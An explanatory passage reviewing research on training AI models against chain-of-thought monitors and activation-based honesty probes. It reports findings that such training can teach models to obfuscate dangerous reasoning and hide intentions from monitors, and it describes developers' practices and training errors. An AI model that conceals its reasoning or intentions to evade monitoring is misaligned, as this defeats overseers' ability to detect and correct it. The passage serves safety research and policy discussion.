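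Mitrani and colleagues report in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* that models trained against a monitor can also hide dangerous reasoning on new tasks. A developer who used a detector in training only to correct a minor fault might therefore lose the ability to detect a serious one.

Training only on outputs does not fully avoid the problem. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways a chain of thought can become misleading even if the grader never sees it. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And because the answer depends on the reasoning before it, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces both. Zvi's rule may therefore reduce the pressure on a monitor without removing it.

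Kaufmann and colleagues' framework, also discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, helps predict when training on a chain of thought does harm. It classifies cases by whether the reward for the reasoning works with the reward for the output, is unrelated to it, or conflicts with it. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made the reasoning less informative. If the same is true of activations, training on an honesty detector would be safest where the grader already gives honest answers the highest reward. But the main reason to reward internals is to correct cases where the grader rewards a lie more than an honest answer, and in those cases the two rewards conflict.

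Training on activations could be either safer or more dangerous than training on chains of thought. If a model stops writing down its plans, no monitor that reads only the chain of thought can recover them, whereas a developer can fit many different probes to the same activations. But anyone can read a chain of thought and notice that it has become evasive, while developers need another tool to detect a change in the activations and may not know that they need one.

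### What developers say they do

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends that developers, all else equal, not train chains of thought to "look nice". It also asks them to measure how informative their models' reasoning is and to publish the results. It does not suggest relying on chains of thought alone, since a very advanced model might learn to hide its intentions even without such training.

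OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment describes a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the judge that supplies the reward does not see the chain of thought, but an earlier stage trains on it directly by having the model imitate reasoning that refers to the rules. This stage is probably harmless, according to the post, because the reasoning and the answers are meant to follow the same rules. Schoen complains that OpenAI adopted the method without measuring whether it leads to concealment. The post also reports that Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, has said the company keeps the chain of thought from its judge.

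Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed chains of thought to the training signal in several Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. One error went unnoticed for a long time. The exposure in the earlier Opus 4 seems to have happened because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid it. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after discovering the first error. The same could happen with probes, so a company that wants to reserve a probe for audits would need to check that the probe's scores never reach the training system.

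Much less is public about activations. Nanda wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. He regarded this use as experimental and did not think the safety conclusions depended on it. Two months later, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* described the status quo as "little to no training" against detectors that read a model's internals. Both accounts suggest that, in early 2026, companies rarely or never rewarded leading models for their activations. But neither is a company's statement about its own training, and companies do not publish their full methods, so undisclosed use is possible.
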